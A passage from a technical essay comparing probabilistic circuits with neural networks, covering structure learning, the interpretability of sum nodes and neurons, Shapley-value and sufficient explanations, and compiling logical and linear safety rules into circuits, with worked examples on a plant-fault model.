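One solution is to choose regions that can be checked separately for each group of variables that the circuit multiplies. This makes inference exact again, but the regions are less flexible. The other is to keep the slanted regions and calculate bounds, using one box inside each region and another around it. In the example, a box inside the region could have an area of 0.25, and the smallest box around it has an area of 1. If the points are spread evenly over the square, we learn only that the region's probability is between 0.25 and 1, when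 it is actually 0.5. The experiments so far are a proof of concept and don't show that the design scales better than ordinary circuits.

Ju's SymCircuit tries to improve the choice of structure. A Transformer writes out a circuit as a sequence of symbols, and grammar rules ensure that the circuit is smooth and decomposable. The Transformer first learns to imitate circuits from LearnSPN. SymCircuit then fits the weights of each circuit the Transformer writes and rewards the Transformer according to how well the circuit models the data. Ju also found that rewarding only the decisions that affect the structure, instead of every symbol, reduced the number of trial circuits needed by a factor of 33.

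SymCircuit was meant to improve on LearnSPN, a greedy algorithm from 2013. On NLTCS, a standard test dataset with about 16,000 records, it closed 93% of the gap to LearnSPN but still did slightly worse. Ju has preliminary results on a dataset with 69 variables, far fewer than the 3,072 colour values in an ImageNet32 image.

### What would settle the question

No published comparison yet shows how the gap between circuits and neural networks changes with scale. Zhang and colleagues compare circuits with one another at equal compute, but take the neural models' scores from other papers. Zhao and colleagues train circuits and Transformers on the same data, but their largest models have about 13 million parameters.

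A better test would train circuits and Transformers on the same text, with the same vocabulary and a wide range of computing budgets, and plot prediction loss against computation. If the two curves run parallel, a circuit needs some fixed multiple of a Transformer's computation to do equally well, and developers could decide whether exact inference is worth the extra computation. If the circuits' curve flattens while the Transformers' keeps falling, no realistic amount of computation would close the gap. For images, the test should score whole images, so that the score reflects how well each model captures the relations between patches.

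Such curves would measure the training methods as well as the circuits. To separate the two, researchers could generate data from a large circuit with known weights and train a new circuit with the same structure on it. The new circuit could in principle match the data's distribution exactly, so any shortfall that remained with plenty of data would come from training. If circuits learned such data well but still did badly on real text and images of the same size, their limited expressive efficiency would be the more likely cause.

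## Is a large circuit easier to understand than a large neural network?

A developer might accept a somewhat less accurate model if people could understand it better. Advocates often call circuits interpretable, which can mean that every node has a defined probabilistic meaning, that people can tell what a learned node stands for, or that a program can compute exact explanations of a circuit's outputs. One of these can be true of a circuit without the others, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

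### What a sum node means

Peharz, Gens, Pernkopf and Domingos proved the claim about defined meanings in *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks* (2017). They also fixed a gap in the earlier account of sum nodes as latent variables.

The earlier account attached an indicator to each input of a sum node. In the plant circuit, "inner" would get a latent variable Z, with [Z=1] multiplying "sounded" and [Z=2] multiplying "silent". But "no-fault" doesn't contain "inner", so it doesn't depend on Z. The root would add an input with scope {F, A, S, Z} to one with scope {F, A, S}, which breaks smoothness. Summing over both values of Z would count the no-fault branch twice, so the total would be 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.9 instead of 1.

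We repair this by multiplying "no-fault" by a distribution over Z, such as a fair coin. Any distribution will do, because Z has no effect on the alarm or the shutdown when there is no fault. The total is 1 again, and the probabilities of F, A and S stay the same.

Each weight is now a conditional probability. The weight 0.95 is the probability that Z=1, given that the choices higher in the circuit led to "inner". A program can also update these probabilities exactly. After a shutdown, the probability that the plant had a fault and took the "sounded" branch is 0.09405 / 0.10405, or about 0.904. In an ordinary neural network, a neuron's output of, say, 3.2 has no built-in meaning, so researchers have to find out by experiment what it does.

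### Why a meaning is not a name

From this kind of meaning, we can learn how likely a latent state is and how it affects the other variables, but not what it corresponds to in the plant.

Suppose the training data record alarms and shutdowns but not faults. A mixture of two components, each of which treats A and S as independent, can represent their joint distribution exactly. Here are two such mixtures:

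| Mixture | Weights | P(A=1) in each component | P(S=1) in each component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by alarm | 0.113 and 0.887 | 1 and 0 | 0.834 and 0.011 |
| Split by shutdown | 0.104 and 0.896 | 0.906 and 0.021 | 1 and 0 |

Apart from rounding, both mixtures give the same probability to every combination of A and S. For example, an alarm with a shutdown has probability 0.113 × 0.834 in one and 0.906 × 0.104 in the other, which is about 0.094 either way. The latent state stands for an alarm in one mixture and a shutdown in the other, but it doesn't stand for a fault in either. Training rewards only the fit to the data, so both mixtures score the same. Infinitely many other mixtures also produce this distribution, because a mixture of this kind has five adjustable numbers and the distribution fixes only three. The starting weights largely determine which one a program finds.

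If the data had included a variable for faults, an indicator such as [F=1] could have linked a branch to them. But most states in the largest circuits have no such link. The circuit that Zhang and colleagues trained on Text8 has 524,288 hidden states, and one person spending a minute on each would need more than four working years to look at them all. Their image circuits have 16,384 states per latent variable, so one latent variable for each of the 64 pixels in a patch would mean more than a million states.

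Latent variable distillation uses a neural network's features to initialize the circuit's latent states. This makes the states easier to understand only to the extent that someone understands those features, and further training can move the states away from them.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Sum-Product Networks* (2019), Vergari, Di Mauro and Esposito remarked that these circuits had mostly been used as black boxes for estimating probabilities. They applied visualisation techniques from neural-network research to the nodes of learned circuits and tested whether the nodes' values were useful features for classification.

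The defined meanings do make such an investigation easier. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually search a large collection of text or images for inputs that make it fire strongly, and they have to choose the threshold for "strongly". With a circuit, a program can fix a latent state, draw samples from the exact distribution that state defines, and calculate how likely the state is for any given input. A person still has to look at the samples and work out what they have in common, which may be nothing that people have a word for.

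### Wentworth's argument and the replies

The sceptics' argument about labels comes from *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth mainly argues that, without labels, working out what a node represents is as hard in a probabilistic model as in a neural network.

On this view, labels can do harm, because a person who sees a node labelled "tree" may assume without checking that it represents trees. Wentworth suggests we may be lucky that neural networks are the most capable systems, because their unlabelled nodes accurately reflect how little we know.

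One commenter replied that structure matters even without labels. A neural network can perform almost any kind of computation internally, while a system built on a Bayesian network produces its answers through a known inference algorithm. The commenter argued that discovering that a neural network was running Bayesian inference on some large Bayesian network would be enormous progress, even if that Bayesian network were still unreadable. Anyone who uses a Bayesian network directly already knows this much about how their system works. The commenter added that restricting the computation should leave less room for dangerous behaviour and less to inspect.

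Wentworth called this a decent argument and accepted part of it, but said that the Bayesian network itself, without the inference algorithm, has basically the same structure as a neural network. Both are graphs that limit which quantities can directly affect which others.

A probabilistic circuit doesn't separate the model from the inference algorithm, but the commenter's point still applies. Before looking at the weights, we know that every node averages or multiplies distributions and that the root gives a probability. This rules out less for larger circuits, because a large enough circuit can represent any distribution over a finite set of assignments, including one that describes very undesirable behaviour.

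Another commenter distinguished systems made of parts with separate jobs, such as a world model, an inference algorithm and a planner, from systems trained end to end for overall performance. When the parts have separate jobs, people can compare each one with what they expect it to do, though the system may perform worse as a result. Wentworth agreed that this makes probabilistic models more interpretable in degree, but held that the central problem of matching internal parts to the world is the same for both. The commenter accepted that the difference was one of degree but was unsure whether it was large. The argument applies little to large circuits, because nobody assigns separate jobs to their latent states and the usual training adjusts all the weights together to fit the data.

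A commenter raised the further objection that being smaller hardly matters when both models are huge. If a probabilistic model needs five unlabelled parameters for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to understand. But if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can read either. The commenter thought a better title would have said that logical and probabilistic systems can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

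On hard tasks, a circuit that matched a neural network's accuracy would probably have more parts to read than the network. Zhao and colleagues showed that a circuit may need many states to make confident predictions that a Transformer can make with a small internal state.

One commenter in the discussion also challenged the idea that useful models are always unreadable, citing the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator. Each is too complex for one person to know completely, but people can still understand it part by part. Human engineers designed those parts, however, and another commenter doubted that a program would produce similarly understandable parts if it learned a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated than today's readable examples.

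### Which inputs were enough?

Exact explanations of a circuit's outputs avoid the problem of names because they refer only to the observed variables. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Eric Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) introduced one kind, which is a small set of inputs that is enough to predict the model's decision. If we knew only those inputs, the model would very probably make the same decision once the rest were filled in.

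The classifier that computes the probability of a fault from the alarm and the shutdown reports a fault if that probability is above 0.5, which happens only when both occur. When it does, an engineer may ask why. If we know only that the plant shut down, the probability that the alarm also sounded, and so that the decision is the same, is 0.906. If we know only that the alarm sounded, the probability of the same decision is 0.834. If we require a probability of at least 0.9, "the plant shut down" is a sufficient explanation and "the alarm sounded" is not. A purely logical explanation would need to mention both, because it has to hold in every possible case.

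The answer depends on the joint distribution. If the alarm and the shutdown were independent, an alarm would accompany a shutdown only 11.3% of the time, and the shutdown alone would explain very little.

Calculating the probability of the same decision is hard in general, even for naive Bayes models. The average output is often much easier, because it is an expectation of the kind that circuits can compute exactly under the right structural conditions. It also provides a guarantee. Given only the shutdown, the classifier's average output is 0.9135. If p is the probability of the same decision, those cases have outputs of at most 1 and the others have outputs of at most 0.5, so

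0.9135 ≤ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5,

which means that p is at least 0.827. The true value, 0.906, is above this bound.

A program also has to choose which of the 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs to report. Wang and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps only the most promising sets at each stage. The guarantee still holds for the set it returns, but a smaller set might have been enough.

### Shapley values

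A Shapley value divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to share out the winnings of a cooperative game. To apply it to a model, imagine that we reveal the inputs one at a time and record how much each one changes the average output. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. As a formula,

φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ],

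where T runs over all sets of inputs that don't contain i, and v(T) is the average output when we know only the inputs in T.

For the fault classifier, the average outputs when both events have occurred are:

| Inputs revealed | Average output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.100 |
| alarm | 0.841 |
| shutdown | 0.914 |
| both | 0.998 |

Revealing the alarm first raises the average output by 0.741, while revealing it second adds only 0.085. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 0.413. The shutdown adds 0.814 if revealed first and 0.157 if revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0.485. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.100 to 0.998, apart from rounding.

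With twenty inputs, there are about a million sets, and a program can go through them all if each takes one fast pass through a circuit. An image patch with 64 pixels has far too many sets for this, so the program needs some way to avoid listing them.

Van den Broeck, Lykov, Schleich and Suciu worked out when such a shortcut exists in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2021). They proved that if the inputs are independent, computing Shapley values, usually called SHAP in machine learning, is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor.

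We can see why by revealing each input with probability t and drawing it at random otherwise. The average output is then

Σ_T t^|T| (1 − t)^(n−|T|) v(T).

This is an ordinary expectation under a different set of independent probabilities, so it can be computed without listing the sets. Repeating the calculation for n + 1 values of t gives enough equations to solve for the total of v(T) over all sets of each size. Doing this once with input i always revealed and once with it always hidden gives all the totals needed for the Shapley formula.

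Arenas, Barceló, Bertossi and Monet also proved that Shapley values take polynomial time to compute for logical circuits that are deterministic and decomposable, again with independent inputs. The same problem is #P-hard for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of classifier, under the same assumption, because even computing the classifier's average output is #P-hard.

Independence is often a bad assumption. If we treated the plant's alarm and shutdown as independent, the classifier's average output with nothing revealed would be 0.030, although faults occur 10% of the time. But Shapley values are hard to compute without independence. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing them is #P-hard for naive Bayes distributions, even when the classifier is trivial. It is also #P-hard when the distribution is just the frequencies in a dataset.

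For a naive Bayes model, one of the smallest and most tractable circuits, each term in the Shapley formula is easy to compute. But there are exponentially many terms and, unless standard assumptions in complexity theory are wrong, no general shortcut for adding them up. This seriously weakens the claim that circuits provide exact explanations.

Shapley values are easier to compute for some distributions with dependent features. Marzouk and de la Higuera showed in 2024 that they take polynomial time for decision trees and a few other kinds of model when the inputs form a Markov chain, in which each variable depends directly only on the one before it. Revealing one variable in a chain makes the variables before it independent of those after it, so the calculation splits into separate parts. In a naive Bayes model, by contrast, every revealed feature changes the probability of the class and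 so affects all the hidden features.

For other circuits, a program can average over a sample of the orders. Each term is exact, and only the average is approximate. With a neural network and dependent inputs, the terms usually need approximating too.

Even an exact explanation may not help a person much. A list of 200 pixels that were enough to determine a decision could be correct but give almost no insight into why those pixels mattered.

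### A circuit with named nodes

The most developed recent attempt to use a circuit as an explanatory tool comes from fuzzing, a software testing method that looks for bugs by running a program on many generated inputs. *ExplainFuzz* (Baiget, Maene and colleagues, 2026) turns the grammar of an input format, such as the database language SQL, into a probabilistic circuit and trains the circuit on example inputs. A tester can then query the circuit or generate new inputs from it.

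Each node in the circuit has a known role, although nobody would read all of them. There is a sum node for each combination of a grammar symbol and a stretch of the input. For example, one node might represent "positions 6 to 12 form a WHERE clause". Below each sum node is a product node for each combination of a grammar rule and a way to divide the stretch in two. An input of up to 35 tokens has 630 possible stretches, so a grammar with 100 symbols would start with 63,000 sum nodes, before the program removes the ones it can't reach from the root.

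These labels are better than the decorative ones Wentworth describes. A node for a WHERE clause can be non-zero only for strings that the grammar accepts as WHERE clauses, so if we deleted the label, we could recover it by checking which strings the node accepts. However, the labels come from the grammar, and training changes only the weights. An ordinary probabilistic grammar has one fixed probability for each rule, but the circuit can give the same rule different weights in different places, and we can't tell from the labels why they differ.

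Testers can use the circuit to find the probability of a particular input, the probability that an input contains JOIN, the probability of HAVING given GROUP, or the most likely token after HAVING. For one set of training queries with very similar structures, the circuit gave WHERE a probability of 0.98 and both JOIN and UNION a probability of 0.00. A tester could tell from these figures that the generated queries would hardly ever test joins. But the tester could have learned this by counting tokens in the training data. Baiget and colleagues checked the circuit against such counts, and the two matched closely. The circuit should be more useful for questions about rarer combinations.

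The grammar-based circuit had the lowest perplexity in five of seven formats. For SQL it scored 1.34, compared with 1.52 for a probabilistic grammar and 1.41 for a hidden Markov model. For commands to the database Redis, which are short and have little nested structure, it did worse than both, scoring 2.19 compared with 2.13 for the grammar and 2.09 for the hidden Markov model. GPT-2 scored 280.93 on SQL, but it is a small language model from 2019 and had only five example queries in its prompt, so its score is a poor guide to how neural networks compare.

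The grammar helps generate valid inputs. When a hidden Markov model without a grammar generated 100,000 samples of another format, only 12.9% parsed.

Baiget and colleagues also planted 15 bug patterns in an SQL test system and ten in an XML one. They compared their method with Grammarinator, which makes small changes to existing inputs. The percentages are averages over several sets of starting examples.

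| | SQL bugs found | XML bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Grammarinator | 35.3% | 10% |
| Circuit | 39.7% | 82.5% |
| Circuit, conditioned on chosen tokens | 63% | 100% |

For SQL, most of the gain came from conditioning, in which a tester required every input to contain a certain token. This was partly because of how the researchers defined the bugs. An SQL query triggered one if it contained certain tokens in a certain order and referred to a sensitive column, so requiring one of those tokens was bound to help. Conditioning also lets a tester control the circuit's output without necessarily understanding what the circuit has learned. None of the study's three research questions was about whether testers understood the circuit or could predict its behaviour.

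There seems to be no published experiment that tests whether people understand a large learned circuit, let alone whether they understand it better than a neural network.

### Neural networks may be more readable than they looked

Advocates of circuits usually contrast them with neural networks, which they describe as black boxes. In 2026, several researchers argued that neural networks are less opaque than this description suggests.

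For years, the main obstacle to interpreting individual neurons was polysemanticity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

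In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find the original examples, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. His working hypothesis is that most of the apparent mixtures follow an understandable pattern, in which a neuron starts with one job and gradually takes on related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share.

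In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "poles" and estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. As the essay acknowledges, the new figures depend on how weak an activation the auditors consider and what they count as one job.

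In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using a description, another AI model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test for a neuron with a narrow subject, because a passage about Colorado looks very different from a random one. The descriptions seem to be less complete than that accuracy suggests, because when a model used them to simulate a neuron token by token, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also report that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

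Other work partly supports this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons work as well as sparse autoencoder features for describing a model's computation with few parts. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also doubts that superposition occurs in MLP neurons, but expects something like it in the residual stream, which carries information between a Transformer's layers. If so, the information passed between neurons would be compressed even if the neurons themselves were readable.

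Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) says Nanda objects that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Other critics in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* were harsher. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of the best models' workings.

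Cammarata and these critics could both be largely right, because describing each neuron doesn't explain the whole model. Tigges and colleagues could remove the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied with only a 2.9% rise in prediction loss, which suggests that only a small share of neurons matter at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. To explain why the largest model produced a word, someone would have to work out how hundreds of thousands of neurons combined, even with a perfect description of each.

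Large circuits have the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that their text circuits could ignore up to 90% of the hidden states at each step, which would still leave more than 52,000 in the largest circuit. A circuit combines its states only by averaging and multiplying probabilities, which is simpler than what neurons do. But nobody has published an audit of a large circuit's states to compare with the 90% figure for neurons. Someone could do one with the same method, by having an AI agent describe each state from samples and then measuring how well the description predicts when the state is likely.

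### A test with people

Researchers could test which kind of model people understand better by training a circuit and a neural network to the same accuracy on the same data and giving each to a different group of people. A less accurate model is often easier to understand only because it has learned less, so the two should be equally accurate. Circuits would have to be able to compete on the task, which could be modeling hospital records with a few dozen variables or a restricted form of text.

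Each group would get the best tools for its model, including exact marginals, conditional samples and sufficient explanations for the circuit, and neuron descriptions and attribution methods for the neural network. Another group should get only the inputs and outputs, since people can learn a good deal about a model just by trying it out. If AI agents help one group, they should help the others too.

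Participants would first predict the model's outputs on new inputs, including unusual ones. Then they would try to correct a fault that the researchers had planted. For example, the training data might make a hospital's scanner type look like a sign of disease, and participants would have to find this false connection and remove it without making other predictions worse. Correcting a fault is a harder test than predicting outputs, because a person can guess a model's output without knowing which part of the model produced it.

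Circuits might be well suited to correction. If an engineer changes the plant's false-alarm rate from 0.02 to 0.05, a program can calculate exactly how every marginal changes. The probability of a fault given an alarm, for instance, falls from 0.841 to 0.679. But the engineer must first find the right weight, and in a circuit with half a million unnamed states, that may be harder than calculating the effects of changing it.

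The experiment could also test Wentworth's argument. Two groups would get the same circuit, one with named nodes, as in ExplainFuzz, and the other with random strings in place of the names. If the second group did much worse, most of the first group's understanding would come from the names. If it did about as well, and both groups did better than the group with the neural network, the circuit's structure would be helping people understand it.

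## Writing a formal specification into a circuit

A developer may be able to specify what a large circuit must or must not do even if nobody can read the circuit. The simplest formal language for this is propositional logic, which combines yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not". A program can turn a rule in this language into a circuit and multiply it by a probabilistic circuit. The product gives the exact probability that the rule holds, and a new distribution in which outcomes that break the rule have zero probability.

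### From a formula to sums and products

Take the rule "if there is a fault and an alarm, there is a shutdown". It fails only when F=1, A=1 and S=0, so it means the same as "no fault, or no alarm, or a shutdown". To turn a formula into arithmetic, we replace each statement about a variable with an indicator, each "and" with a product and each "or" with a sum. The result should be 1 if an assignment satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. But a direct translation gives

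[F=0] + [A=0] + [S=1],

which equals 3 when there is a shutdown without a fault or an alarm. The sum has to be deterministic, so we rewrite it with alternatives that never overlap:

[F=0] + [F=1] × ([A=0] + [A=1] × [S=1]).

It is easy to make a mistake when writing a specification into a circuit. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) compiles the rule that a picture of a cat or a dog is a picture of an animal. One step in its appendix uses "cat" and "dog" as alternatives, which overlap if the picture shows both. A circuit built that way would count that case twice and get six solutions instead of five. Using "cat" and "dog but no cat" avoids the overlap.

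Products have to be decomposable. Suppose we want to combine the rules "a fault always sets off the alarm" and "an alarm always shuts the plant down". Each rule allows three of the four combinations of its two variables. If we multiply their circuits and count solutions in one pass, we get 3 × 3 = 9, although F, A and S have only eight combinations. The error occurs because both factors depend on A. We can avoid it by splitting on A first:

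[A=0] × [F=0] × ([S=0] + [S=1]) + [A=1] × ([F=0] + [F=1]) × [S=1].

Setting every indicator to 1 now gives 2 + 2 = 4, the correct number of solutions.

This kind of translation is an example of knowledge compilation. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, first published in 2002, Darwiche and Marquis (2011) describe it as moving as much of the computation as possible into a preparatory phase. Compiling a rule may take a long time, but it happens only once, and many later queries are then fast. The paper compares more than a dozen kinds of compiled circuit by size and by the queries each supports. Decomposability alone is enough to check quickly whether a formula has any solution. Counting solutions also requires determinism, and under standard assumptions this requirement makes the circuits for some formulas much larger.

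Darwiche and Marquis also distinguish languages that people can read and write from those meant for compiled circuits, which need not be readable. So a person should check the rule as written and leave the compiled circuit to software.

A popular compiled form is the sentential decision diagram, which Darwiche introduced in *SDD* (2011). Each decision in the diagram pairs conditions on one group of variables with formulas about another group. For any assignment to the first group, exactly one condition holds. The vtree, the tree of variables introduced earlier, determines the groups. If it separates F from A and S, the shutdown rule becomes a choice between "no fault, with any values of A and S" and "fault, with either no alarm or a shutdown".

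A fully simplified diagram is unique for a given vtree, so a program can check whether two differently worded rules are equivalent by compiling both with the same vtree and comparing the results. The program can also combine two diagrams with "and" or "or" in polynomial time. The older ordered binary decision diagram, which engineers use to verify hardware, is a special case that branches on one variable at a time.

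### Applying the shutdown rule to the plant

Let p be the plant circuit and c the circuit for the shutdown rule. For any assignment x, the product p(x)c(x) is p(x) if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't. Therefore

P(rule) = Σ_x p(x) c(x)  and  p(x | rule) = p(x) c(x) / P(rule).

The two circuits are compatible because both separate F from A and S, so a program can multiply them efficiently. The no-fault branch of the plant stays the same, because the rule allows everything there. The "silent" branch stays the same too. In the "sounded" branch, the rule removes the possibility S=0, so the input s(0.99) becomes 0.99 × [S=1]. To find the probability of the rule, we sum out all three variables:

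| Node | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| sounded | 0.99 + 0 | 0.99 |
| silent | 0.2 + 0.8 | 1 |
| inner | 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 1 | 0.9905 |
| fault | 1 × 0.9905 | 0.9905 |
| no-fault | 1 | 1 |
| root | 0.1 × 0.9905 + 0.9 × 1 | 0.99905 |

The rule holds with probability 0.99905. The missing 0.00095 is the probability of a violation, 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.01.

Dividing the product by 0.99905 gives the distribution conditioned on the rule:

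| Probability | Original circuit | Conditioned circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The rule holds | 0.99905 | 1 |
| Fault | 0.1000 | 0.0991 |
| Alarm | 0.1130 | 0.1122 |
| Shutdown, given a fault | 0.9505 | 0.9596 |

Conditioning the circuit on the rule does not change the plant. If the plant's shutdown valve sticks in one of every hundred faults with an alarm, it will keep sticking at that rate, but the conditioned circuit will give those events probability zero because they violate the rule.

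The probability of a fault falls because the excluded case involved a fault. Repairing the valve would instead leave that probability at 10%, because a better valve doesn't prevent faults. If the repair guaranteed a shutdown whenever the alarm sounded during a fault, we would represent it by replacing s(0.99) with s(1) in the "sounded" branch.

In one sense, conditioning changes the model as little as possible. For any distribution q that obeys the rule,

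KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_rule) − ln P(rule),

where p_rule is the conditioned distribution. The last term doesn't depend on q, so the divergence is smallest when q equals p_rule. Here the minimum is −ln 0.99905, or about 0.00095. But if the original circuit was correct, the divergence in the other direction, from p to p_rule, is infinite, because p_rule rules out something that can happen.

### Weighted model counting

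In logic, a "model" of a formula is an assignment that satisfies it. Weighted model counting gives each assignment a weight and adds up the weights of those that satisfy the formula. If every weight is 1, this counts the models, and if the weights are probabilities, it gives the probability that the formula is true.

In the simplest version, each variable has its own weights, and an assignment's weight is the product of the weights for its variables' values. A smooth, decomposable and deterministic circuit computes the total in one pass. But this weighting treats the variables as independent. Using only the plant's marginals, we would estimate the probability of a violation as 0.1 × 0.113 × 0.896, or about 0.0101, which is more than ten times the true value.

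One way to include dependence is to encode the distribution in the formula. For a Bayesian network, a program adds a yes-or-no variable for each entry in the network's tables, and a constraint that makes the variable true exactly when that entry applies. For example, one variable is true exactly when there is both a fault and an alarm, and has weight 0.95 when true and 1 when false. The probability of a complete assignment is then the product of its weights. Kisa, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams*, note that many probabilistic reasoning systems use such a reduction. If the distribution is already a circuit compatible with the specification's circuit, multiplying the two gives the same answer without the extra variables.

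### Building the rule in before learning

Conditioning starts with a finished model and removes what the rule forbids. Kisa and colleagues instead compile the rules into a sentential decision diagram before learning a probability for each branch. In the resulting probabilistic sentential decision diagram, every forbidden assignment has probability zero and every allowed one can have a positive probability.

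Their example is a department with courses in logic, knowledge representation, probability and AI. Students must take logic or probability, AI requires probability, and knowledge representation requires AI or logic. These rules allow nine of the sixteen combinations. The data record the choices of 100 students:

| Combination | Students | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, AI | 54 | 54% |
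| Logic, knowledge representation | 13 | 14.4% |
| Logic, probability, AI | 0 | 0.6% |
| Logic, knowledge representation, AI | 0 | 0% |

No student chose either of the last two combinations. The first is allowed, so it has a small positive probability, but the second is forbidden because it includes AI without probability.

The probabilities are learned by counting. Thirty of the 100 students took logic, and six of those thirty did not take knowledge representation. Twelve of the thirty took probability, and three of those twelve took AI. Among students who took logic, the diagram treats knowledge representation as independent of the other two courses. The probability that a student took logic, probability and AI but not knowledge representation is therefore 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.006. Each weight is a conditional probability given a logical statement about the observed variables, so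 its meaning is clearer than that of a weight on an unnamed latent state. When every variable is observed, counting gives the best-fitting weights without the repeated passes of expectation-maximization.

Kisa and colleagues also tried to measure how much knowing the rules could help. On 20 standard datasets, they treated every example missing from both the training and the test data as impossible. On a collection of newsgroup posts, the diagram's average log-likelihood was −18.91, while the best of four other methods scored −156.77. The comparison is unfair because the diagram had information from the test data that the other methods lacked. Even with this advantage, the diagrams scored slightly worse than the best methods on the two smallest datasets. The results show how much a correct and very strict rule can help, but not how well the diagrams predict without one.

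Later researchers found ways to learn the rules or the structure from data. Antonucci, Facchini and Mattei (2021), in *Structural Learning of Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams under Partial Closed-World Assumption*, infer the rules from the training data but loosen them so that some unseen combinations remain possible. In their preliminary tests, the circuits generalised well as long as new data stayed within these looser rules. Liang, Bekker and Van den Broeck (2017), in *Learning the Structure of Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams*, learn the structure from data while keeping rules that a person supplied.

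A rule can also constrain the probabilities themselves, such as by requiring two events to be equally likely. *On Constraint Definability in Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2020) describes how to train sum-product networks under such constraints and argues that the same method works for probabilistic sentential decision diagrams. One model could then combine both kinds of rule.

Because these diagrams are structured-decomposable, a developer can later add another compatible rule by multiplication. Removing variables is harder. Shen, Choi and Darwiche (2016) showed in *Tractable Operations for Arithmetic Circuits of Probabilistic Models* that no polynomial-time method can always sum out some of the variables and produce a diagram of the same kind.

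### Rules about quantities

Many safety rules set numerical limits, such as a maximum pressure or a minimum distance from an obstacle. A limit on one variable is easy to handle, because the circuit can cut off that variable's input distribution at the limit. A rule such as "x + y is less than 1" is harder because its slanted boundary, like those of the Voronoi regions described earlier, prevents the integral from splitting into separate integrals over x and y. Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction*, say that rules combining such inequalities have no equivalent circuit with the properties needed for tractable inference.

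They use polynomials instead, since a polynomial can be integrated exactly over any region with flat sides. Their "probabilistic algebraic layer" accepts any constraint that combines linear inequalities using "and", "or" and "not". A program divides the allowed region into convex pieces and then into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. It evaluates the polynomial at a few fixed points in each piece and adds the results using fixed weights. The answer is exact if there are enough points for the polynomial's degree.

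One of their examples is a square with sides of length 2, centred on the origin, with a triangular obstacle inside it. The triangle has a base and a height of 1 and is symmetric about the vertical axis. Suppose the density before applying the rule is proportional to a + by₁², where y₁ is the horizontal position and a and b are not negative. The allowed area is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. The integral of y₁² is 4/3 over the square and 1/48 over the triangle, which leaves 1.3125. The total to divide by is therefore

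3.5a + 1.3125b.

The numbers 3.5 and 1.3125 depend only on the region, so a program can calculate them once and reuse them whenever a and b change, which helps when a neural network chooses new coefficients for each input. If a new obstacle appears, the program can also compute the exact probability of hitting it by integrating over its area.

Kurscheidt and colleagues tested the method on the paths of pedestrians, bicycles and cars filmed by drones at Stanford University. They marked by hand the areas where nobody could go. Integrating their largest polynomial over the more complicated map took 17 seconds. The resulting model fitted the data about as well as mixtures of Gaussians of similar size and put no probability in the forbidden areas. A normalizing flow put about 1.2% of its probability there in one scene and 0.6% in the other. The zero is mathematically guaranteed only for the map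 as the researchers drew it, and a cyclist could still cross a lawn that they marked as forbidden.

The integration is manageable because the map has only two dimensions. In many dimensions, integrating a polynomial exactly over even one convex region is NP-hard. The method also can't represent curved boundaries exactly, and Kurscheidt and colleagues leave non-linear rules to future work.

### When compilation blows up

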